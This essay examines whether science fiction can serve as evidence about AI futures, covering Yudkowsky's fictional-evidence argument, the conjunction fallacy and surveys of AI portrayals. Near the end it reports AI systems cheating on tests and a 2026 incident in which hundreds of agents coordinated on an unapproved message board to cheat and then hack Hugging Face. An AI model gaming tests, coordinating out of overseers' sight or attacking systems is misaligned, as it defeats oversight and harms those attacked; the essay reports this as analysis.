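A story can be easy to follow even when what it describes is impossible, and mathematics has clear cases. There is no largest prime number, because multiplying together all the primes up to the supposed largest and adding one gives a number with a prime factor that was not among them. Yet a novelist could write a gripping scene in which a professor announces the largest prime, and most readers would follow it without trouble. More detail about the professor wouldn't make the discovery possible. Detail doesn't make the space travel in Richard Garfinkle's *Celestial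 Matters* possible either, though he works out at length how it would go if Aristotle had been right about the heavens.

Jack Vance's *The Languages of Pao* is a more awkward case because its premise once looked like a serious hypothesis. A ruler's adviser creates castes of warriors, engineers and merchants by giving each group its own language. This works only if language fixes how its speakers see the world, which De Smedt and De Cruz say is probably false. They are content to ask what could happen if it were true. That may be enough for a philosopher, but someone making plans also has to know how likely the premise is to be true.

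To judge whether a conceivable story is also possible, a reader has to check that the premise could come true and that the consequences would follow from it. Vector's editors doubt that authors can do either for the reader. They write that people who treat science fiction as a kind of scenario analysis expect authors to predict "the future given x" and to know which values of x allow a prediction, which the editors find no more believable than an elf on a unicorn.

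Chiang's premise that AIs must be raised slowly, one at a time, looks shaky now. Developers trained today's chatbots on enormous collections of text and can copy the finished model as often as they like. If advanced AI continues that way, the story's years of patient raising and its worn-out owners no longer apply. The bankrupt supplier, the obsolete platform and the illicit copy are still relevant, because none of them depends on slow learning. Removing the premise and checking which parts still apply is a good way to read any story of this kind.

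Readers don't have to take the author's word for the consequences, and this is the best reply to the critic. They already know that people buy puppies and abandon them, and that companies drop products that lose money. They would have balked if all of Blue Gamma's customers had happily kept paying for twenty years. This kind of knowledge also counts against Heinlein, whose narrator says of the Moon's private revenge killings that there is "no problem" either way. Readers who have heard of feuds will ask what happens when the dead man's friends blame the wrong person.

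This largely explains how an invented story can teach something about real possibilities. The reader already had the evidence, scattered among things she knew about pets, start-ups and old software, and the story gave her a reason to put it together. But she still has to check the story against what she knows, and people often don't. De Smedt and De Cruz cite an experiment by Marsh and colleagues in which participants read stories containing made-up information and then claimed to have known it beforehand.

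Even a careful reader struggles to judge whether a character is plausible when its mind is unlike ours. Digients are easy to judge because Chiang made them so much like small children. When Jax offers to get a job so that he can pay Ana to play with him, we believe it because a child might say it, but that is no reason to think that a machine would. Occasionally, we can also check the logic behind a character's behaviour. After one owner praises her digient, Natasha, for hugging another that is crying, Natasha promptly pushes a third one over, hugs him and looks round for praise. A toddler might do the same, but any learner that wants praise, and gets it for comforting others, has a reason to make them cry. That holds even for a very strange mind, provided that it does seek the reward.

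Chiang briefly describes a stranger kind of mind. A group of hobbyists commissions an alien species with three legs and tentacles, and lets people speak only an artificial language around it. One of Blue Gamma's designers wonders how long the hobbyists will continue, since raising these creatures offers none of the fun of raising the pets. If Chiang had written that the aliens grew up gentle, or treacherous, readers would have had nothing in their own experience to judge that by.

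Advanced AI may be more like the aliens than like Jax. Finn calls it "a dangerous category error" to pretend that today's systems resemble people, and suggests that a large language model might be better understood as something like a forest or a flock of starlings. If he is right, a reader who relies on her sense of what is believable could accept a plot in which the AI behaves like an ambitious man and reject a more accurate one because the AI's behaviour seems to have no motive. She can still judge the people in the story. Whatever she thinks of the machine, she can reasonably believe that the grid's operators would ignore an alarm after forty false ones.

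## Why a story is not evidence about the future

Readers of Chiang's novella could check its plot against what they already knew about pets and start-ups, but it is easy to start treating the plot itself as knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks people do this all the time. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time he introduces the subject, the first thing he hears about is *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The entry *generalization from fictional evidence* on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around his essays, defines the mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected for fiction. It traces the term to his 2003 talk.

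Yudkowsky grants that nobody who mentions *The Matrix* claims it is true. His essay makes six claims about subtler mistakes, and the claims need different kinds of support.

- Authors answer to the needs of storytelling, which differ from the needs of forecasting. This is a claim about how people make fiction.
- A story cannot carry a probability distribution. This is a claim of logic.
- A story picks one detailed possibility out of a vast number, without the evidence needed to single it out. This is logic too, plus an assumption about how little authors know.
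- A famous story fixes the question that people go on to debate. This is psychology.
- People remember stories as if they were historical cases. This is also psychology, though it takes logic to show why they shouldn't.
- Other people's inventions take the place of the reader's own thinking. This is psychology again, and Yudkowsky considers it the most damaging of the six.

To support his claim about storytelling, Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes defeating robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Readers could try to correct for this good-story bias, but Yudkowsky thinks they would still be making a mistake.

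### What would make a film evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if we would expect to see it more often when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In symbols, with *H* for the hypothesis and *E* for the observation:

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds of *H* before × *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*).

The grid planner had reason to give a 2% chance, or odds of 2 to 98, to a future in which her control software resists a shutdown. After seeing *The Terminator*, she gave it 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. For the film alone to justify that change, a studio would have to be about sixteen times as likely to make it in a world where her software will one day resist as in a world where it won't. Nobody in Hollywood in 1984 could tell which of those worlds they were in, so the film was almost equally likely to be made in either, and her estimate should stay at 2%.

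A story may provide some evidence about the future, because its author may know something relevant. Yudkowsky describes a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Someone remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think so, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't all that powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was using events in a novel to argue about a real technology. He could have said instead that Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, for reasons that may or may not have included his honest forecast. If a choice like that multiplies the odds of a prediction by 1.05, a probability of 2% rises to about 2.1%. A story is therefore weak evidence of what its author believes, and an interview with the author would be better.

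Real events, unlike stories, are evidence about the future. In *Making History Available*, Yudkowsky says that fiction isn't drawn from the same distribution as our universe. He also describes the opposite error to treating fiction as evidence, which is being too little moved by things that did happen. For example, a planner who often thinks about Skynet but has never read the report on a neighbouring utility's last blackout is making both mistakes.

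### Ten details at 80%

Yudkowsky shows that a story can't give probabilities for its details and stay readable. In his example, the hero boards an alien ship holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. He says a character can be ignorant, but the author can't write "I don't know" and so has to decide everything, down to the colour of someone's earrings.

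Each thing the author settles makes the whole story less likely to come true. This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that two things together are never more probable than either one alone:

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*) ≤ *P*(*A*).

If a story has ten independent details, each 80% likely, a reader could find every one plausible, but the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such details, it is about 1%. If the details aren't independent, the same calculation works as long as each 80% is the chance of that detail given all the earlier ones. If 80% is instead the chance of each detail considered separately, details that tend to come true together could raise the chance that all of them are true, though never above 80%.

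None of this would matter much if people felt a story becoming less likely as it became more detailed. Often they feel the opposite.

### Linda and the forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85% chose it.

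Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on a plainer version. Internists did no better in their own field. They read about a patient with a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. On problems of this type, an average of 91% ranked the usual and unusual symptoms together as more probable than the unusual one alone.

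Fiction writers routinely supply causes and motives, which also made events seem more likely. One group judged how likely it was that a convicted smuggler under investigation had killed one of his employees. Another group judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second description cannot be more likely than the first, because it excludes murders committed for any other reason. Yet 50% of the second group thought the murder more likely than that he was a drug addict, compared with 23% of the first.

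Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when they asked about the future. Students gave a 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in 1983. Other students gave a 3.1% chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Those asked only about the suspension gave it 0.14%. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* the suspension gave the pair 0.47%, more than three times as much. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises anyone with a favourite futurist to count the details that futurist adds to each prediction.

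The forecasters have a defence that the students who judged Linda lack. Each forecaster saw only one version, so the first group may simply not have thought of Poland. If so, their 0.14% was too low, and the mention of an invasion reminded the second group of a real possibility. A story could also remind a planner of a possibility she had missed. But once she has thought of the invasion, her estimate for a break in relations *by any route* must be at least as high as her estimate for a break by that route. Most of the students and doctors put their two statements in the wrong order even though they saw both together.

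Other psychologists have disputed what these experiments show. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when the experimenter asks about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's own research but much less with his attempt to overturn the original findings. A related objection is that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and some students may have heard it as "fits the description". Tversky and Kahneman had run one experiment that avoided the word. Students could win $25 by picking a sequence of colours that later came up on a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% picked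 the longer sequence, so the ambiguity of "probable" can't fully explain the result. The planner could still try Gigerenzer's approach by asking in how many of a hundred grids like hers the whole plot would happen.

Tversky and Kahneman have an explanation that fits AI stories particularly well. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely both are to happen, and their answer to the first question raises their answer to the second. The planner's 2% might come from a 2.5% chance of ending up with software that both wants to keep running and controls the switches, multiplied by an 80% chance that such software would resist a shutdown. Nearly all of the two-hour film is about what follows from the premise, so she remembers the 80% and might well raise her estimate to 25%.

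### A hundred bits

Besides the conjunction rule, Yudkowsky makes a logical claim about how a story came to be discussed at all. Evidence can be measured in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. In the game of twenty questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from about a million, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Yudkowsky says that someone who asks whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is jumping to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth considering.

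If we take his numbers literally, the capsules start at odds of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and each bit of evidence multiplies those odds by two.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | less than one in 10³⁰ |
| 98 bits | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 bits | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 103 bits | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Raising the probability from 20% to 89% takes five bits of evidence, and most people would call that step finding out whether the idea is true. The other 98 bits represent the work of making the capsules one of a handful of ideas worth asking about. Someone who starts by asking "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" skips that work, which Yudkowsky says includes weighing what we can and can't predict, deciding which questions are important, and allowing for things nobody has thought of.

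Nobody has counted the bits needed to specify *The Matrix*, and the number depends on how much detail the description includes. "Machines keep some people captive" takes far fewer bits than a description that includes the capsules. The argument still holds, because any future described in enough detail to film is very unlikely before any evidence is considered. If nearly all the effort of predicting goes into singling out a possibility, then a source of good candidates would be extremely valuable, though Yudkowsky doesn't draw this conclusion. It would therefore be worth knowing whether fiction is such a source.

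### What a famous film does to a conversation

He has much less evidence for his claims about psychology. He writes that *The Matrix* makes people picture robot armies defeating humans after a long struggle, so they ask who will win rather than how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how far the outcome depends on the way people first build it. Journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he compares to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich.

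One reader of the essay rightly commented that the journalists' question has a simple answer, "No." A bad question doesn't have to control the debate, though whether it usually does is an empirical matter. Yudkowsky argues by analogy. He points out that glimpsing a single word can affect people's probability estimates, and asks how much damage a two-hour film could do. A film might have more effect than a word, or less, because the audience knows it is fiction. Experiments on imagining and believing are a better guide than the analogy.

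Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people treat the *Terminator* films as a precedent even though they don't believe the events happened. The films gave 29 August 1997 as the date of a nuclear war, and viewers didn't spend that day in fallout shelters. But when he says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people answer, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" To him, they sound as if they were citing a real war on another planet much like ours.

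Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people form categories from whatever they see. Someone who has seen three zebras expects the fourth to behave like the others. In the same way, someone who has seen three Borg, the cyborgs of *Star Trek*, expects anyone with a computer connected to their brain to be cold and heavy-footed, although nobody has ever met a Borg. This seems right about many conversations, but he is relying on the ones he remembers, and he had no reason to write about people who watched the film and reasoned sensibly afterwards.

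His last claim, that remembered fiction replaces a person's own thinking, is the hardest to check, because we would have to know what the person would have thought of without the film. The same problem came up with the planning group that spends so long discussing one vivid future that it has no time left for two dull ones.

### A plot offered as a candidate

Much of this argument assumes that someone is treating the story as a forecast or a precedent. A story can instead be offered as a possibility to consider, with no claim about how likely it is. An engineer's sketch of a bridge failing at one joint gives no probability either, but inspectors can still use it to decide where to look. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set limits on probability judgements, but say that they become highly misleading as the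 main tool for assessing probabilities.

An improbable plot can also illustrate a much more probable kind of event. Suppose there are a thousand ways for the planner's operators to lose control of their software, each with a 0.01% chance, and at most one of which can happen. A story about any one of them will almost certainly not come true. But the chance that one of the thousand happens is 1,000 × 0.01%, or 10%, and a responsible planner would spend money guarding against that.

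The reader still has to decide what kind of event the plot is an example of. *The Terminator* is about operators who try to shut down an AI too late, but it is equally about a military that automated too much, and about metal skeletons with guns. These have very different probabilities, and nothing in the film shows that the first is the right one to choose. A reader who chooses badly ends up treating something like the Borg as a likely future.

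Tversky and Kahneman also point out that a careful plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely, while a story follows a single chain of steps that all look likely. People who judge probabilities by telling themselves stories will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that one of these many failures will happen. The planner could both give far too much weight to Skynet's route and give too little to the total chance of losing control.

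### Insight without evidence

*Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), a LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky's essay, accepts that fiction provides little evidence but argues that it can provide insight. The main form of insight is a hypothesis that the reader had never considered but that deserves more than a negligible probability before any new evidence comes in.

A perfect reasoner would not need science fiction to imagine possible futures. It would already have considered every hypothesis and given each a sensible probability, so a novel could teach it only about novelists. People can't think of every hypothesis, and they often fail to see what follows from what they know, so they can learn without new evidence. For example, someone who learns the proof that there is no largest prime can settle a question she couldn't settle before, even though she has observed nothing new about the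 world.

The planner's original three futures did not include software that resists a shutdown, so she had given it a probability of zero. In the odds formula, zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so by her own figures even a dozen engineers' reports of such software shouldn't have changed her mind. The film gave her no evidence for the fourth future, but it was useful because it led her to correct the zero, and after that the reports could change her estimate.

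A commenter on the 2010 post goes slightly further and says that a hypothesis is more likely to be true if it has occurred to somebody, because the thinking behind it will usually make it better than a random guess. That is reasonable, since nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities in Yudkowsky's example are presumably nonsense, and a screenwriter throws out nonsense without noticing. So the film already supplies some of the 98 bits, though nobody can say how many.

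Another commenter objected that in a sane world people would get their ideas about the future from serious analysis, because someone who asks directly what could happen should do better than someone looking for a barely plausible setting for an entertaining story. He contrasted the Terminator with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything else to make more. The person he was answering conceded the point, but could have replied that the paperclip maximiser is also invented. Its inventors chose its features to make an argument clear, while the film-makers chose the Terminator's to entertain. This is a reason to prefer some invented scenarios to others, but not to reject them all.

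In the same discussion, one reader keeps an insight from a story while discarding its plot. He says he got his first idea of an efficient goal-seeking agent from the T-1000, the shape-shifting robot in *Terminator 2*, but adds that a real one would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear line of sight, and that Skynet could have sent a bomb instead. *1984* had seemed to give another reader an amazingly useful new perspective, but he later decided it had made him too paranoid and reconsidered what he had taken from it. The post ends with the question of whether people can learn to pick out the insights, and nobody in the discussion offered a method.

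### The fallacy turned on its author

Years later, some readers accused Yudkowsky of the same fallacy in his long dialogue "On Fleshling Safety". In it, two machine beings, Klurl and Trapaucius, discuss a planet Trapaucius has found, where soft creatures called "fleshlings" have begun to make hand axes and bows. Trapaucius is certain that the fleshlings will never build nuclear weapons and that they will accept correction from their makers. Klurl thinks his certainty is unjustified. When the machines arrive, the fleshlings turn out to be humans who already have nuclear weapons, and the woman the machines kidnap for questioning deceives them. Trapaucius stands for people who are confident that training will make an AI obedient. Yudkowsky asks readers to treat the piece as nonfiction framed as a fictional dialogue.

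One reader objected that Yudkowsky's story used its fictional frame in place of an argument. The character Klurl worries about the things that turn out to be true, and he looks wise because the author knew the answer. The reader wrote a parody in which one character fears that a random device will print 8,888,888,888. His friend gives silly reasons why it won't, the number comes up, and the first character gloats. Refuting the silly reasons had not made that number any more likely. The reader called Yudkowsky's method an argumentative sleight of hand and a case of generalising from fictional evidence.

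A defender replied that Klurl's examples aren't fictional evidence, because humans exist and did go from bows to bombs. Klurl also makes no firm prediction, saying only that Trapaucius shouldn't rule these things out and that one can sometimes do better by saying "I don't know". (Yudkowsky had written in 2007 that an author can't say those words, though a character can.) The critic answered that true details aren't enough to make a story evidence. People do pray and win lotteries, but a story in which someone prays and then wins is still fictional evidence for the power of prayer. The defender agreed, but contrasted it with a story in which someone fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. That story seems fair because classes usually help, while prayers are hardly ever followed by a jackpot.

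The defender is right that the dialogue refutes Trapaucius's claim that creatures with bows could never make a nuclear weapon, his strongest claim. One real case is enough to show that they could. But as the critic says, it doesn't show how often such creatures succeed. Yudkowsky picked the one planet where everybody already knows the result, and as another reader remarked, if someone seeded many Earths with simple life, very few of them might produce a technological civilisation. Human history therefore shows that what Klurl fears is possible, and a reader who finishes the dialogue thinking it probable got that impression from the ending. The defender's own test supports the same conclusion, because a reader can judge whether the woodworking story is fair only if she already knows how often classes work, and she can't learn that from the story.

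## Which AI futures science fiction shows and which it leaves out

Even a reader who treats science fiction as a source of suggestions rather than evidence depends on which stories reach her. Authors, publishers and studios choose those stories, mostly with an audience in mind. If they all favor the same kinds of story, thousands of stories could leave out the same futures.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes a "good-story bias" in how we judge possible futures. People get much of what they hear about the future from films, television and novels. If these also shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overrate futures that make good stories because they feel familiar, and dismiss duller ones as too far-fetched. One such dull future is humanity suddenly dying out without a fight, which nobody makes films about. To correct for this bias, we should move some probability from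 the exciting futures to the dull ones. However, Bostrom only supposes that fiction affects people this way, which would have to be tested with experiments on audiences, and he calls the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

Correcting for fiction's influence is hard, because a future that would make a dull story isn't necessarily likely. Everyone dying without warning would make a poor film, and so would every AI company slowly going bankrupt. The grid planner would have to know which of her estimates fiction had distorted and by how much, and Bostrom gives no figures for that.

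The same preference for good stories affects which futures people hear about. Bostrom's paper describes an AI future that would be very hard to sell as a story. Machine minds, and human minds copied onto computers, can reproduce almost instantly, so they evolve much faster than animals. Some of them, which Bostrom calls hobbyists, spend part of their resources on things we value, such as play. Minds that only work outcompete them, and the hobbyists may eventually die out. Nobody attacks anybody, the change doesn't happen on any particular day, and the winners may not be conscious. Bostrom thinks this future has a significant probability. He sets it out in eleven numbered steps, which he compares to "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments".

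Fiction had already covered some of the other disasters on his list. He refers readers to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* for an example of a world government so stable that it stops all progress. He also adds an entry for "something unforeseen" to each of his four categories of disaster, but novelists can't depict a disaster they haven't thought of.

### What a plot needs

In a 1990 article on nanotechnology in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8*, the physicist and novelist John Cramer explained why good storytelling and accurate prophecy don't mix. The economist Robin Hanson repeated the passage in 2006 as an account of science fiction's biases and wished somebody would produce a more detailed one. The passage lists five constraints on authors.

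- A story needs conflict and tension, and a technology that can do too much spoils both.
- The future has to look enough like the present for readers to find their way around.
- Most stories extend a trend or two and make few radical changes, for the same reason.
- A novel can follow only a few people closely, while thousands of people matter in a real technological revolution.
- Characters can't be much more intelligent than their author.

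The last constraint is the most serious for stories about advanced AI, because the AI may be far cleverer than any author. Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* avoids it by keeping its characters in suspended animation while technology advances uncontrollably and the rest of humanity vanishes. The characters then wake and investigate a murder. As Cramer remarks, Vinge also skips the event, so a reader learns very little about how it happened or how anyone might have prepared.

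Cramer calls the genre's record unimpressive. No story he knew of had predicted AIDS, junk bonds or the end of the Iron Curtain, and the nuclear war that so many stories had described never came. Only the missed events count against the genre's coverage, because a nuclear war could have happened and people were right to consider it.

Science fiction's list of possible AI futures is biased, but it may also be the longest one available. Hanson observes in *The Economics of Science Fiction* that academics hardly discuss anything beyond the near future because they don't want readers to mistake them for sloppy wishful thinkers, so most of the discussion takes place in science fiction.

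### Bodies, extremes and missing machinery

Cramer's constraints suggest which futures authors will avoid, and several researchers have since looked at what authors actually wrote about AI. In December 2018, Price's Leverhulme Centre and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a review based on four workshops with more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists and policymakers. *Portrayals and perceptions* found that the best-known stories in the English-speaking West usually give AI a human body, often an exaggeratedly male or female one, and end in either utopia or disaster.

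The review gives several reasons why science fiction puts AI in humanlike bodies. People regard themselves as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and film and television need roles that actors can play. Examples include the muscular Terminator and the beautiful robot Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014). The man who judges whether Ava has human-like intelligence is not an expert, and her maker picked him because he would find her attractive.

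Each extreme hope about AI has a matching fear. AI frees people from work or makes them obsolete, and it keeps them company or cuts them off from each other. Few stories show it doing a little of each. The review gives two reasons why this pattern persists. Stories in which nothing goes wrong are dull, and films are expensive to make, so studios copy what has already sold. The director Lana Wachowski complains that "movies are green-lit based on past movies". But the review adds that this copying could also speed up change, because one unconventional success gives studios a new kind of film to copy.

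Most of this is the judgement of people who met to discuss the subject. The review cites one quantitative analysis, of a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that films about AI repeatedly deal with control and the loss of it. The review also states that it covers only part of the world. In Japan, the typical intelligent machine is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat, so a planner could add to her list just by reading translations. According to the review, humanoid robots also crowd out other subjects, including the one she works on, the robustness of digital infrastructure.

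In 2020, Jennifer Chubb, who studies how people communicate science, and two colleagues interviewed 25 scholars, in fields from computing to literature, about which AI stories are missing. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports that the scholars thought the dominant stories presented AI either as a threat or as a cure for everything. They saw a lack of stories about how people live with AI day to day and what people might want from it.

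One of the scientists interviewed suggested replacing the word "AI" in a story with "software" and checking whether the story still makes sense. The planner's cancelled drills pass this test easily, but a machine that longs to become a real boy does not. The test is good for identifying stories that are really about people. Using it to rule stories out would be risky, though, because advanced AI may do things that sound absurd when said of ordinary software. The researchers also acknowledge that they relied on experts' views of which stories are common and which are missing, and did not count any stories.

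Jo Lindsay Walton read short science fiction, mostly from roughly the past ten years, for *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (SFRA Review, 2024), and found that it mostly leaves out machine learning, the method behind nearly all the AI now in use. In machine learning, a program adjusts a huge number of internal settings until its output scores well against some standard, usually on a large collection of examples. People choose the examples and the standard. Most writers still ask the questions of the last century, such as whether a machine can feel or love, and whether it will rebel. Even Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018) is, apart from one short passage, about robots who build a space elevator and then revolt.

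Science fiction writers who borrow ideas from AI research often turn them into something more familiar. Researchers struggle to explain why a trained system produced a particular answer, and Kazuo Ishiguro uses this problem in *Klara and the Sun* (2021), where a scientist wants to open up the robot Klara's mind. But Klara narrates the novel and explains herself very well. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), an AI stores the complete text of every work it has been given. Real language models generally don't do this, but many people think they do. Walton argues that an invention that matches a common misconception won't make readers see anything differently. It also doesn't show them a new possibility.

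Walton gives no figures, so it is hard to say how rare the exceptions are. They include several Chinese writers and a group of stories about life under "the algorithm". In one, Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023), a man keeps uploading pictures of petty crime so that the police will send more resources to his area. Walton also expected chatbots to change the genre quickly, possibly before the article was in print.

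### Books that widen the range

Some older books get around Cramer's constraints. In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), scientists have spent generations studying an ocean that covers a planet and seems to think. It produces living copies of people from the researchers' memories, and nobody finds out why. Lem didn't have to be as clever as the ocean, because the novel is about people failing to understand it. The ocean isn't an AI, but the planner could use it to imagine a system doing something elaborate that seems aimed at her staff and that years of study might not explain.

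Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965) collects comic tales about two robot inventors, Trurl and Klapaucius, whose names Yudkowsky scrambled for his own dialogue. Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter N. Klapaucius tells it to make Nothing, and it starts removing things from the universe. He stops it before everything is gone, but it can't bring back most of what it removed, because those things don't begin with N.

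In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), copies of people live as software and must buy computing power on the open market. Even rich copies run more slowly than the outside world, and poor ones run so slowly that they lose touch with it. Readers who know only stories about robot wars would probably not have considered that the price of computing could determine how much life a person gets to experience.

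Science fiction has a partial match even for Bostrom's dull future. Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) is about aliens who are highly intelligent but not conscious, as some of the winners in Bostrom's eleven steps might be. Watts makes the story exciting by sending a spaceship to meet them, and so leaves out the slow competition, which Bostrom thought people could prevent only by acting early.

These books show that the genre reaches further than its famous films. But anyone can defend a genre by picking a few good books.

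### Five features of AI in 2026

It is fairer to start from what happened and look for it in earlier fiction. AI in 2026 has five features that a planner in 1990 might have wanted to know about. The systems learned much of what they can do from text that people wrote. They talked fluently long before robots had much skill with their hands. Huge numbers of people use them, often on a monthly subscription. Hundreds of them can work together. Some systems cheat on the tests meant to measure them.

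#### Learning from human text

*The Cyberiad* also has a good match for today's language models. Trurl wants to build a machine that writes poetry, so he reads twelve thousand tons of it. He decides that a poet's mind is the product of a whole civilisation, and simulates history from the beginning to supply one. The finished machine writes verse on demand, on any subject and in any style, and the human-like poets around it despair. Lem's machine learns from simulated history rather than from poems, but he saw that its skill would have to come from the culture. Mary Shelley came close to this idea in 1818, when she had Frankenstein's creature educate itself by reading Milton, Plutarch and Goethe.

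#### Talking before doing

The Royal Society recounts a medieval legend in which the scholar Roger Bacon made a bronze head that could answer any question but had no hands. Isaac Asimov, who influenced later robot stories far more, imagined robots that could do physical tasks before they could talk. The robot in his early story "Robbie" (1940) looks after a little girl and plays with her, but can't speak.

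#### Mass use by subscription

In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), ordinary homes have a "logic", a screen with keys that connects to a central store of information. One faulty logic makes all the others answer any question, including how to commit murder without being caught. The technicians can't turn the system off because everything depends on it. Other stories show AI products that people have to keep paying for. In Ted Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010), the company Blue Gamma sells food for its digients, which are digital pets. In Philip K. Dick's *Ubik* (1969), a talking front door won't open until the tenant puts in a coin.

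#### Hundreds of cooperating agents

An AI agent is a system that works through a long task by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents had been using the board to help each other cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined the attack, which grew out of the cheating (Greenblatt, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company didn't learn of the breach until a week later.

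In "Microcosmic God" (1941), which Cramer discusses, Theodore Sturgeon foresaw that someone could set problems for a crowd of fast workers and lose track of what they were doing. A biochemist breeds a race of tiny, super-intelligent creatures who live and work very fast, and he gets inventions out of them by exposing them to dangers they must overcome to survive. By the end, the creatures are behind an impenetrable shield, making progress in unknown directions, while humanity waits nervously for them to come out. The creatures are living beings rather than software, and they work for their keeper in a laboratory on a scale no company has matched.

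#### Gaming the test

Chiang's digient Natasha pushes another digient over so that she can hug him and earn praise, which gets her the reward without the kindness it was meant to encourage. Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) mentions machines that take shortcuts in their data and miss the real goal. But Liu was drawing on problems researchers already discussed, so he was describing this behavior more than predicting it.

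#### Marking the test

Fiction therefore has a match for all five, but only by a loose standard, because several of the matches involve creatures, legends or coins. Anyone who runs this test also knows the answers beforehand and can keep looking until something fits. None of these stories has agents that cooperate in order to cheat, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

The incident also weakens one complaint about fiction. In 2018, the Royal Society objected that many stories concerned either a tiny part of AI research or things that were "decades if not centuries away". A story written that year about hundreds of AI systems secretly organising an attack on a company would have looked like a distraction from real problems, but less than eight years later such an attack was a real problem. A story's distance from today's technology is a poor guide to whether it belongs on a list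 of possible futures. The complaint about bodies has held up much better, since none of the agents had a body.

### Why hits are cheap

Five matches sound impressive until one considers how many stories there are. Suppose a feature of the future has only a 1% chance of appearing in any given story, and that authors write independently of each other. With *N* stories, the chance that at least one of them has it is

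1 − 0.99^*N*.

| Stories | Chance of at least one match | Matches to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

With a thousand stories, a match is almost certain even if every author is guessing. The five matches are about what we should expect from that many varied guesses, so they are no evidence that science fiction writers can predict the future.

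The guesses have to vary. If the thousand stories are all versions of ten originals, the chance that at least one is right falls to 9.6%, the same as for ten stories. Studios reduce this variety when they copy past successes.

Stories are much less likely to include a particular combination of features than a single one. On the same assumptions, the chance that a given story has two particular features is 0.01%, so a thousand stories have only about a 10% chance of containing one with both. The chance that any of them has all five is about one in ten million. As we would expect from these odds, Lem, Leinster, Sturgeon and Chiang described different parts of 2026, and no single author described the whole.

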